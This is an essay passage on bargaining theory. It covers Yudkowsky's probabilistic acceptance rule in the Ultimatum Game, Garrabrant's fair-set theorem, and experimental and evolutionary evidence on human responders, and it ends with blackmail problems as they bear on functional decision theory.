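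Procedures that fall short of the frontier can avoid the problem. For example, the players can flip a coin and let the winner choose the outcome. The winner picks her favourite, so nobody gains by lying. But in situation 1 each player would get only 0.5 on average, when both could have had 0.95.

The proof shows only that a player can sometimes gain by lying, and the gain could be small. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that the gain is as large as possible under several well-known procedures. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can get any single outcome that both players prefer to no deal by claiming that every other outcome would be worse for her than no deal. In the $10 game, a Responder would say that any share below $9 is worse to her than nothing, which has the same effect as committing to refuse it. If both players lie like this, they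 usually get no deal.

Leaving the frontier does not by itself stop people from lying. Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that, under any agreed procedure, a liar who knows an honest player's preferences can choose any outcome that some honest partner could have obtained from her, by pretending to be that partner. The only procedures that give him no reason to lie seem to be versions of the coin flip, which lose much of the gain from trade. Yudkowsky's principle deals with a narrower problem, in which both players know what each deal is worth but one misrepresents what he thinks is fair.

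### A rule for accepting unfair offers

The Responder in the Ultimatum Game cannot propose a compromise such as (10, 11), but she can choose at random whether to accept or refuse. A commenter on the 2013 post applied this to the four-round game. If the row player accepts (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise defects throughout, the column player expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would get from the split she considers fair. She expects 10.4, which is much better than 8.

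Yudkowsky's version for the $10 game, the probabilistic acceptance rule, adds a small penalty. A Responder who considers $5 her fair share accepts any offer of $5 or more. She accepts a lower offer of $q with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

The Proposer's expected payoff is (10 − q) × p. If the exponent were 1, this would always be $5, and he would have no reason to prefer a fair offer to an unfair one, as in Armstrong's proposal. The extra 0.01 makes his expected payoff fall slightly as he lowers the offer.

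| Offer | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

Small disagreements waste little money under this rule. If the Proposer thinks $4.99 is fair and offers that, the Responder accepts 99.8 per cent of the time, so the expected waste is about two cents. If she always refused less than $5, she would waste the whole $10 over a difference of one cent. But if she accepted everything close to $5, Proposers would soon make every offer a little lower than it could have been.

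The Responder bears almost all of the cost. Compared with a fair offer, an offer of $4 lowers the Proposer's expected payoff by one cent and the Responder's by $1.67. As with a flat refusal of $1, an updateless Responder still follows the rule after seeing the offer, but a CDT Responder would not.

The Proposer can use the same rule in reverse. Suppose he thinks $5 is fair and faces a robot programmed to refuse anything below $9. If he always offered $9, any Responder who could rewrite her own code would turn herself into such a robot. Yudkowsky says he should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55 per cent. The robot's expected payoff is then at most $4.95, so its programmer would have done slightly better by having it demand $5. The Proposer could also offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which would leave the robot with an average of $4.50. Or he could offer $5, which the robot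 would refuse, and get nothing.

This reasoning applies only if whoever designed the robot, possibly the robot itself, had Proposers like him in mind. A farmer whose field yields less grain than he thinks he deserves should still harvest it, because the yield does not depend on how he responds.

Arbital applies the rule to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no known final round. In each round, a player gets $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. An LDT player can announce that she will cooperate in two rounds out of three if her opponent always cooperates, and will always defect if he ever defects. A CDT opponent accepts, because he gets $4 every three rounds instead of $3, while she gets $7.

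Suppose an agent thinks a fair split is $6 each every three rounds, but her LDT opponent demands $7 for himself. She can accept his terms with a probability of 74 per cent and otherwise defect in every round. He then expects $5.96, slightly less than the $6 he would get on her terms, and she expects $3.74.

The rule requires a player to know how much the other side stands to gain. Players know this in a laboratory game where they divide $10, but often they don't elsewhere. In the earlier example of the used car, the owner values the car at $5,000 and the buyer values it at $8,000, so a price of $6,500 splits the gain evenly. If the buyer convinces the owner that he would pay at most $6,000, an offer of $5,500 looks like an even split, and an owner who follows the rule accepts it every time. The buyer then gets $2,500 of the $3,000 gain.

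### Responders who accept too readily

A Proposer who can't tell Responders apart makes his offer to the average of them, so one Responder's leniency affects what others receive. Yudkowsky considers a population in which most Responders accept $3 with a probability of 70 per cent. An offer of $3 then earns the Proposer 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, and he does better to offer $5. But some Responders are "doves", who accept $3 with a probability of 90 per cent and so give him $6.30. If a fraction d are doves, an offer of $3 earns him

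4.90 × (1 − d) + 6.30 × d = 4.90 + 1.40d

This is more than $5 if more than one Responder in 14 is a dove (d > 1/14). A Proposer who cares only about money then offers everyone $3, including Responders who were following a sensible policy.

The rule with an exponent of 1.01 is much more fragile. It accepts $3 slightly more often, with a probability of 71.2 per cent, which leaves the Proposer less than two cents worse off on average than a fair offer would. If about one in 78 Responders is a dove, the low offer becomes profitable. Such a small penalty deters low offers between two players who know each other's code, but not in a population with even a few doves.

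The other Responders can make up for the doves by refusing more often. To keep a $3 offer unprofitable, they can accept it at most 69.4 per cent of the time if one in ten Responders is a dove, and at most 52.9 per cent of the time if half are. This might explain why human Responders refuse low offers more often than the rule recommends.

In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky likewise argued that the list of acceptable deals must get worse for the other side quickly enough that a few exploitable players don't make it worthwhile for others to shift their fair points. The right penalty thus depends on who else is in the population. It should be close to zero among players who can read each other's code, and larger among strangers.

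### The rule with a different fair point

Yudkowsky claims that a player cannot gain by setting her own fair share higher or lower than other people set it. This makes the fair point resemble a Schelling point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. But the claim assumes that other people's fair points are already set, and the rule works just as well when those points divide the money very unevenly.

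Suppose both players consider $7 the Responder's fair share, so that the Proposer's is $3. She accepts an offer below $7 with probability

p = (3 / (10 − q))^1.01

Neither player gains by changing policy alone, just as when both consider $5 fair. If the Proposer offers $7, he keeps $3. If he offers $6, the Responder accepts about 74.8 per cent of the time, so he expects $2.99. If he offers $5, he expects $2.98. If she raises her demand to $8, the reversed rule has him offer it with a probability of at most 87.4 per cent, so she expects at most $6.99, which is less than the $7 she would otherwise get.

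The same reasoning works for any other division, including the textbook one, in which the Responder's fair share is $1. The rule can therefore protect a fair point that the players already agree on, but it does not determine what that point is.

Players can lose much of the money when they disagree about the fair point. If the Proposer considers $5 fair and offers it to a Responder who considers $7 fair, she accepts 59.7 per cent of the time. On average, each gets $2.98 and they waste $4.03 of the $10, even though both follow the rule correctly. The Proposer could get $3 by offering $7, but this would teach Responders to ask for more.

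Dafoe, Clifton and colleagues argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) that researchers usually test learning algorithms in games with one cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on. Many real situations have several Pareto-optimal outcomes that the players rank differently. In these situations, the usual methods for encouraging cooperation can fail because the players follow different norms.

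An even split is obviously appealing when two people divide $10, and formal definitions of fairness such as the Shapley value also give each person $5. But Yudkowsky does not derive the even split from the decision theory. According to Arbital, it may well be impossible to derive a fair split from first principles.

### Fair sets and the existence of an acceptable deal

The 2013 principle leaves open whether, if every player refuses deals she considers exploitative, there is always an outcome that nobody refuses. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, answered this question in *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017).

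In Garrabrant's model, each player has finitely many actions and may choose among them at random. An outcome specifies the probability that each player assigns to each of her actions. Each player's fair set contains the outcomes in which she does not feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which she exploits others, so "fair" here means only fair to her.

A fair set cannot be arbitrary. There must be a rule that takes any outcome and returns a set of acceptable responses for the player, and her fair set must contain exactly those outcomes in which her own behaviour is one of these responses. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

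- The set of acceptable responses is never empty, and it is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of the responses in it.
- The rule has a closed graph, a form of continuity. If a sequence of outcomes and acceptable responses approaches a limit, the limiting response is acceptable at the limiting outcome.

The conditions imply that a player always has a response that avoids exploitation, whatever the others do. To find a deal, the players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

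Garrabrant proves that such an outcome always exists. Combining all the players' rules gives a single rule that satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash also used to prove that equilibria exist. The theorem implies that some outcome is an acceptable response to itself for every player, so the fair sets overlap. The overlap is closed and bounded, so it contains outcomes that are best for player 1. Among these, some are best for player 2, and so on for each remaining player. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal within the overlap.

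One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 cooperates with probability a and player 2 with probability b. Player 1's payoff is 2b − a and player 2's is 2a − b, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If each player feels exploited when the other gets more, player 1's fair set requires a ≤ b and player 2's requires b ≤ a. The two sets overlap where a = b, and the only Pareto-optimal outcome in that overlap is full cooperation.

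In a second example, each player thinks that she should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give her 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For every unit that she falls short of 1.1, she requires the other player to fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept satisfies

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

where u is the payoff to each. Both get 23/30, or about 0.77, and they cooperate with the same probability. Under Armstrong's proposal, each would get 0.8, the amount that the other considers fair. The penalty therefore costs each player about 0.03, and their disagreement about fairness costs them another 0.2 compared with full cooperation.

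The theorem does not guarantee a unique deal. Suppose player 1 has the fair set from the first example, a ≤ b, and player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever he cooperates. Every outcome in which player 2 cooperates is then acceptable to both and Pareto optimal. In these outcomes, player 1 might always cooperate or always defect, and Garrabrant's procedure picks one of them arbitrarily.

A later post in the series, *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, shows that a player with no actions can also undermine the result. It adds a third player whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff. Any change that helps one player then hurts another, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, and mutual defection qualifies as a deal in the first example. The post refines the definition of optimality to exclude such cases.

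Garrabrant intended the theorem as a step towards a cooperative oracle. An ordinary reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it, and more than one set of answers may be consistent. According to *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction*, the cooperative version would, roughly, choose a consistent set of answers that is Pareto optimal for the programs involved. Each program would still follow its own code, and that code would determine its fair set. The theorem shows that players with different ideas of fairness can always find an outcome they all accept, but like the acceptance rule, it takes those ideas as given.

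### Economic models with contested claims

Economists have also studied bargaining in which players refuse some claims with some probability, but usually for other reasons. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) analyses an ultimatum game in which a claimant takes part of a surplus. The responder sees only an imprecise signal of how much the claimant took, then decides whether to contest the claim. Contesting it leaves both with nothing. For example, a country may not know whether an installation on a disputed island has a military purpose.

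The claimant can demand more than the entire surplus, and would do so if the responder accepted every claim. The responder would lose by accepting such a demand. In the best equilibrium for both players, the claimant takes the whole surplus but no more, and the responder contests the claim if the signal is above a cutoff. She is willing to contest it because she gets nothing whether she accepts or contests.

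With $10 at stake and normally distributed errors, Wolitzky's condition for the cutoff gives the following chances of conflict.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the responder contests the claim |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.3% |
| $1 | 4.5% |
| $5 | 30% |

Both this responder and one who follows Yudkowsky's rule refuse some offers to influence the other side. But the responder in Wolitzky's one-shot game isn't committed to protecting a fair share, and the risk of conflict only stops the claimant from claiming more than the whole surplus. Yudkowsky's Responder gets $5 because the Proposer predicts that she will sometimes refuse an offer even when accepting it would pay her more.

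In a repeated game, Wolitzky's responder can also get a positive share if both players see a sufficiently informative signal. The claimant takes less than the whole surplus, and the responder contests any claim whose signal is above the cutoff, even though accepting would give her more at that moment. If she accepts anyway, the players switch to permanent conflict with some probability. The risk of future losses therefore gives her a reason to contest, as updatelessness does in the one-shot case. If only the responder sees the signal, no strategy in a large class can stop the claimant from taking everything.

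*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) models disagreement about who deserves what more directly. Two parties negotiate, and each knows privately whether its own claim is justified. From time to time, a party can issue an ultimatum that sends the dispute to court, arbitration or war, where the result depends on the strength of the claims. A justified party does so whenever it can, and an unjustified one sometimes bluffs to appear justified. These opportunities can help or hurt an unjustified party. A Responder who says that $7 is her fair share of the $10 faces no such outside test, and the acceptance rule applies to her in the same way whether or not she believes it.

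## Whether people play the Ultimatum Game this way

The probabilistic acceptance rule is advice for agents who know each other's decision procedures. People in experiments lack this knowledge, but they often refuse low offers, which a CDT agent interested only in money would never do. Yudkowsky suggests that they behave more like LDT agents. He thinks people may know from experience how others respond to offers, or may have evolved to act as LDT agents would.

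### What people offer and refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, in which players divided between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the 21 Proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered an even split. When they played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent and only two offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers in this second round. With experience, the Proposers had moved slightly towards the textbook answer, but they were still far from it.

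Some people refuse offers even when the sums are large. Cameron (1995) varied the stakes in Indonesia, using sums of about $2.50, $20 and $100, the largest being nearly eight weeks' output per person. According to Falk, the stakes made no difference to how Responders treated a given offer. But only about 5 per cent of the offers from the largest sum were below a fifth of it, so there were few very low offers to refuse. In an American experiment with $100, some Responders turned down as much as $30.

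Behaviour varies much more between societies. Henrich and colleagues ran the game in small-scale societies, and Falk lists the results, including these:

| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camp), Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |

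The Machiguenga come fairly close to the textbook Responder, since they refused only one of ten offers of about 20 per cent. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* notes that offers in these societies were higher where people had more exposure to markets. This suggests that people learn at least part of what they consider acceptable. An LDT account can allow for different fair points in different places, but it doesn't predict them.

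Proposers seem to anticipate what their Responders will accept. Roth and colleagues (1991) ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. By the tenth round, the most common offer was still half the money in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but only 40 per cent in Jerusalem, where Responders were the most willing to accept any given offer.

### How heavily people punish low offers

Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates of 96, 79, 45, 27 and 20 per cent for offers of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1. He attributes them to one paper without naming it. He also gives separate rates for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses three questions to measure whether someone resists an impulsive answer. The source may be Calvillo and Burgeno's *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015), but this is unconfirmed. In that paper's first study,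 54.3 per cent of 184 participants accepted an unfair offer.

De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, used the same test but found different rates, so their paper is not the source. Their 403 psychology students each responded to ten offers from different Proposers, with €10 at stake each time, and the experimenters paid ten randomly chosen students their winnings. The table compares both sets of rates with the acceptance rule for a fair point of 5, with the Proposer's expected earnings in brackets.

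| Offer out of 10 | Acceptance rule | Rates Yudkowsky quotes | De Neys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% (5.00) | 96% (4.80) | 98% (4.90) |
| 4 | 83% (4.99) | 79% (4.74) | Not offered |
| 3 | 71% (4.98) | 45% (3.15) | 45% (3.15) |
| 2 | 62% (4.98) | 27% (2.16) | 17% (1.36) |
| 1 | 55% (4.97) | 20% (1.80) | 11% (0.99) |

At the acceptance rates Yudkowsky quotes, a Proposer who offers $4 instead of $5 loses six cents on average, close to the one cent he would lose under the rule. Offering $3 instead of $4 loses him another $1.59. People therefore punish offers of $3 or less much more heavily than they need to. As a result, an offer of $3 wastes $5.50 on average, compared with $2.88 under the rule. A brain-imaging study, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, found a similar pattern, with acceptance rates of about 43, 24 and 12 per cent for offers of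 €3, €2 and €1.

Yudkowsky acknowledges the difference. He suggests that Responders may be giving the Proposer, on average, about as much as the Proposer offered them, which fits the offers of $3 and $2 well. He also suggests that harsh refusals might make sense if some Responders are doves, who accept low offers too readily.

But doves alone can't explain these rates, because the rates are averages that already include any doves. An offer of $3 is less profitable than an even split if the average acceptance rate is below 69 per cent, and the average was 45 per cent. Responders would have to be overestimating the number of doves, or punishing for some other reason.

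The high scorers on the reflection test accept $4 about 92 per cent of the time, so a Proposer expects $5.52 from offering them $4 and only $4.95 from offering $5. If $5 is their fair point, they are more lenient than the rule with a slightly unfair offer and harsher than the rule with a very unfair one.

### Unequal outcomes and unkind choices

Economists have a simpler explanation for refusals, which is that people dislike getting less than others. In a standard model by Fehr and Schmidt (1999), a Responder who accepts $q values the outcome at

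q − α × (10 − 2q)

where 10 − 2q is how much more the Proposer gets and α is how much she minds. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses $1 if α is above 1/8, $2 if it is above 1/3, $3 if it is above 3/4, and $4 if it is above 2. The rates Yudkowsky quotes would then imply that 80 per cent of people have an α above 1/8 and 21 per cent have one above 2. Any set of acceptance rates that rises with the offer fits some distribution of α, so such rates alone cannot refute this theory, known as inequity aversion.

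In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept the offer at $8 for the Proposer and $2 for the Responder, and varied what else the Proposer could have offered. Responders were much more likely to accept the $2 when they knew that the Proposer could not have offered more. The alternatives should make no difference to a Responder who cares only about final amounts, because accepting and rejecting lead to the same two outcomes in every version.

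An LDT Responder would also accept the $2 when it is the most the Proposer could offer, because no policy of hers could have raised the offer. Yudkowsky therefore counts the result in favour of LDT. But the result fits theories of reciprocity equally well. In these theories, people reward kind acts and punish unkind ones, and they judge kindness partly by what the other person could have done instead. Offering $2 is unkind if the Proposer could have offered $5, but not if $2 was the maximum.

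Some Responders still refused the $2 when the Proposer had no alternative, so inequity aversion may be part of the explanation. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) supports this. In a preliminary study, people said that refusing low offers was morally right, but in the main experiment, inequity aversion explained refusals better than moral preferences did.

People also accept very unequal outcomes in some other games. In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a shared good one after the other, and only the larger contribution counts. If the first contributes nothing, the second earns the most by contributing four units, which leaves the first with 3.70 and the second with 0.42. If the second also contributes nothing, both get zero, so she is in the position of a Responder offered about 10 per cent. Falk reports that players still converged on the unequal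 outcome, even when they knew each other's payoffs.

He suggests that intentions explain the difference. If the first player contributes anything and the second replies in her own interest, the first gets at most 0.42 and the second gets more. The first player has no even split to offer, so contributing nothing is not obviously unkind.

The result is harder to reconcile with LDT. Suppose the second player thinks it would be fair to flip a coin over who gets the 3.70, so that each player gets 2.06 on average. Under the acceptance rule, she would contribute at most 56 per cent of the time after the first player contributed nothing. The players converged on the unequal outcome, which counts against both this version of the LDT account and a strong dislike of inequality.

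Reasoning about what everyone should do would not produce refusals either. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models people who partly ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and finds that this makes them offer more. But without a social preference such as inequity aversion, they still accept any offer. If nobody ever refuses, someone equally likely to play either role averages $5, however uneven the offers, and any refusal lowers that average. An LDT Responder has a reason to refuse only because the Proposer may have predicted her policy.

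### Reputation and evolution

Outside the laboratory, people can teach others to offer them more by refusing bad deals. Responders may carry this habit into a game played only once with a stranger. Yudkowsky replies that they would then be acquiring a reputation for acting like a rational LDT agent. This may be a fair description, but it isn't evidence for LDT, because a CDT agent would seek the same reputation if it expected enough future bargains.

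Bolton and Zwick (1995) tested whether Proposers make fair offers because they fear refusal or because they don't want to look greedy to the experimenter. According to Falk, hiding individual choices from the experimenter made little difference to offers. In a second version, a Responder who refused lost her own share but the Proposer kept his. In its last five rounds, every Proposer made the selfish offer that game theory predicts. Fear of refusal therefore explains most of the generosity in the ordinary game.

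It is less clear how a willingness to refuse low offers could have evolved. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* sets out the standard objection. In a mixed population, people who refuse low offers earn less than people who accept everything, so the refusers should eventually disappear.

In 2000, Nowak, Page and Sigmund argued that a Responder can earn more by refusing low offers if Proposers sometimes know what that Responder accepted in the past. If uninformed Proposers offer $1, refusing anything below $5 earns more on average than accepting every offer when over a fifth of Proposers are informed. The threshold is the same for an updateless Responder whose policy a Proposer may predict. But in the 2000 model, a Responder's earlier refusals cause the better offers, so the explanation does not require LDT.

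Rand and colleagues (2013) showed that noise can have a similar effect even when the game is anonymous and players meet once. In their model, players copy successful strategies but make mistakes in judging how others play and how well they do. Some Responders therefore refuse low offers, which gives Proposers a reason to offer more. Once low offers are rare, Responders who would refuse them lose little by it, so selection against refusing is weak.

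Topper (2020) simulated competition between decision theories in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. His main simulation uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 7 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect, which represent CDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90 per cent of the time.

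FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually take over. If the signal is right 60 per cent of the time or less, they always defect and do no better than CDT agents. FDT agents that start as a small minority can take over, but only with random mutation. Without it, a population that starts with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent stays at about that ratio.

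The results depend on the assumptions that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice and that no other agent can imitate the FDT signal. Mutation only turns one of the three types into another, so a defector that looks like an FDT agent never appears. Such a defector would get 10 from most of the FDT agents it met.

Topper also simulates Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and discusses a number-guessing game, but he doesn't model the Ultimatum Game. His FDT agents need only recognise each other and cooperate, whereas a Proposer and a Responder would also need compatible ideas of fairness. He argues that people can partly read each other's intentions from their faces and manner. That is plausible in ordinary life, but it gives a Responder no reason to refuse an offer in an anonymous experiment.

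### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Reciprocity and LDT agree about the $2 offer in the 2003 experiment because the Proposer had no unkind intention and the Responder's policy had no influence on him. An experiment could separate the two conditions:

| How the Responder comes to be offered $2 | Reciprocity | LDT |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses $2 over $5, believing that she cannot refuse | Refuse | Accept |
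| A program with no intentions chooses $2 over $5 after predicting how she responds to each offer | Accept | Refuse with some probability |

Someone who cares only about how unequal the outcome is would respond the same way in both cases. The Responder would have to know how the offer came about, and the experimenter would have to convince her that the program can predict her.

A similar experiment could distinguish LDT from concern for reputation. One group of Responders would know that the current Proposer has seen a good prediction of their policy, but that nobody will learn how they respond. Another group would know that the current Proposer has no information about them, but that future Proposers will see their choice. The first group would have a reason to refuse under LDT, while the second would have one if they cared about their reputation. An evolved or habitual tendency to refuse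 might appear in both groups.

De Neys and colleagues found that students with higher scores on the reflection test accepted more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.27. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of the research, also links refusals to intuitive thinking and acceptance to reflection. If people refused because they had worked out that Proposers predict them, reflective people would probably refuse at least as often as others.

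This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's suggestion that the behaviour is instinctive. Anger at a low offer could make people carry out a policy that benefited their ancestors, or one they learned from repeated dealings. The two experiments would then show that people get angry at an unkind choice, or at an offer that depended on how the Responder was likely to react.

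## Threats and blackmail

A Responder who refuses a low offer leaves the Proposer no worse off than if they had never met, but a blackmailer threatens to leave her victim worse off than that. Here, a threat is a conditional plan to harm someone, made only to change what that person does. Carrying it out would not benefit the person who made it.

### A blackmailer who predicts her victim

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case in which a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, which makes the threat credible. If she had to publish the information herself, she would gain nothing by doing so after the victim refused. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts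 that the victim will pay. When the program runs, it sends the victim a letter.

A CDT victim who receives the letter pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An EDT victim does the same, because she already knows the program is running. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Both victims would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

An FDT victim compares what would happen under each answer her decision procedure could give to the letter. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer runs the program and the victim loses $1,000. The victim therefore refuses, because a blackmailer who perfectly predicts a refusal never runs the program or sends the letter.

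If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusing has a cost. Suppose she writes to everyone who would pay, and by mistake to a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1 per cent. At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average, and the FDT victim refuses even when she is holding a letter that was sent by mistake. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay, probably a misprint for 0.11 per cent.)

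More generally, an FDT victim refuses if the blackmailer is sufficiently more likely to write to payers than to refusers. Here the blackmailer must be more than 1,000 times as likely to write to payers, because the harm is 1,000 times the demand. If the blackmailer writes to people at random, payers and refusers are equally likely to receive a letter, so the FDT victim pays.

EDT agents can also lose money to someone who does not threaten them at all. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements holds:

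- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

An EDT homeowner who receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that she has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, so a policy of paying only loses her $1,000 whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay.

### The victim who already has the letter

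In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects to FDT's recommendation to refuse to pay even after the blackmail has happened. He imagines someone who will be ruined unless she pays a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. She would probably have avoided the blackmail if she were the kind of person who refuses, but avoiding it is no longer one of her options.

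If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, an FDT victim refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer is more than a million times as likely to approach payers as refusers. This limits Schwarz's objection to blackmailers that accurate, but does not answer it, because he can stipulate any level of accuracy.

Schwarz acknowledges that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also questions the claim that FDT agents do better, since among people who have received a demand, those who follow CDT lose less. He prefers to compare how theories perform across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

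One commenter replied that an FDT agent can never be in this position if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz answered that his predictor is fallible. A forum user argued that the victim cannot assume she is real, because she might be the hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is considering, and probably is if she refuses. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself. The forum user's argument is more plausible if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation than if she makes a rough judgement of the victim's character, since a rough judgement involves no simulated person who the victim could be.

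Schwarz also thinks a simpler way to design an agent that resists blackmail is to keep CDT and change what the agent wants. A proud victim who would rather harm both himself and the blackmailer than submit has a good reason to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, his pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him. This deters blackmailers just as effectively as FDT does, but it doesn't settle what a victim without such pride should do.

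William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She made her prediction by simulating the agent, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right" and therefore put the bomb in the left-hand box. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death.

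In this case, FDT violates a principle that MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring chooses the best one.

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replied in the comments that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents on all the cases this process produces. Always taking the left-hand box kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases, while always taking the right-hand box costs $100 nearly every time. The first policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶.

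MacAskill doubts that an agent should be guided by its prior beliefs. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that she should choose hummus, because a policy can depend on what the agent learns, and the best policy is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Updateless advice differs from ordinary advice only in special cases, such as when a prediction of the agent's response affected what she observes.

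Another commenter pointed out that the example does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent could adopt the policy of taking the left-hand box unless it contains a bomb. The simulation would then choose "left", and the real agent would avoid both the bomb and paying the $100 in almost every case.

Defenders of FDT also argue that Guaranteed Payoffs would prevent people from making profitable bets. Suppose a good predictor offers to bet $2 against $1 on a fair coin, but pays winners only if he predicts they would have paid him after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay after losing, because paying would cost her a dollar and bring her nothing. The predictor foresees this and won't pay her when she wins, so she loses the chance to make an average of 50 cents per bet.

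Like Joyce, MacAskill separates an act from the disposition behind it, and he suggests using CDT to evaluate both. He and the defenders of FDT could then give the same advice to someone who is choosing what kind of person to become. They would disagree only about what someone who already has the letter should do.

He also points out that most predictions do not involve modelling anyone's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. For the same reason, she would probably pay a blackmailer who chose victims by nationality, unless enough people of her nationality reasoned as she did.

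### A threat that refusing does not prevent

Arbital uses a modified Prisoner's Dilemma to show that an LDT agent can also make threats. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a third option, "nuke", which costs both players $100 if either chooses it. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 sees the move before choosing.

Player 2 uses LDT, so she considers each policy together with the move player 1 would make against it. The table shows three of her policies. It uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before and lists player 1's payoff first.

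| Player 2's policy | Against a CDT player 1 | Against a cleverer player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | He defects: 5, 0 | He defects: 5, 0 |
| Copy player 1's move | He cooperates: 3, 3 | He nukes: −100, −100 |
| Defect if he cooperates, otherwise nuke | He cooperates: 0, 5 | He nukes: −100, −100 |

She chooses the third policy against a CDT player. He predicts this and cooperates, because getting nothing is better than losing $100, so she extorts the highest payoff in the game.

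The cleverer player 1 has worked out how player 2 chooses her policy, and he nukes unless her policy is to cooperate unconditionally. If player 2 follows logical decision theory (LDT) and applies Arbital's formula, she finds that every other policy loses her $100, so she cooperates unconditionally and gets nothing.

The formula gives this result because it treats player 1's way of responding as fixed. But he adopted that way of responding only because players like her surrender to it. If her procedure reliably led her to refuse, he would have no reason to threaten her.

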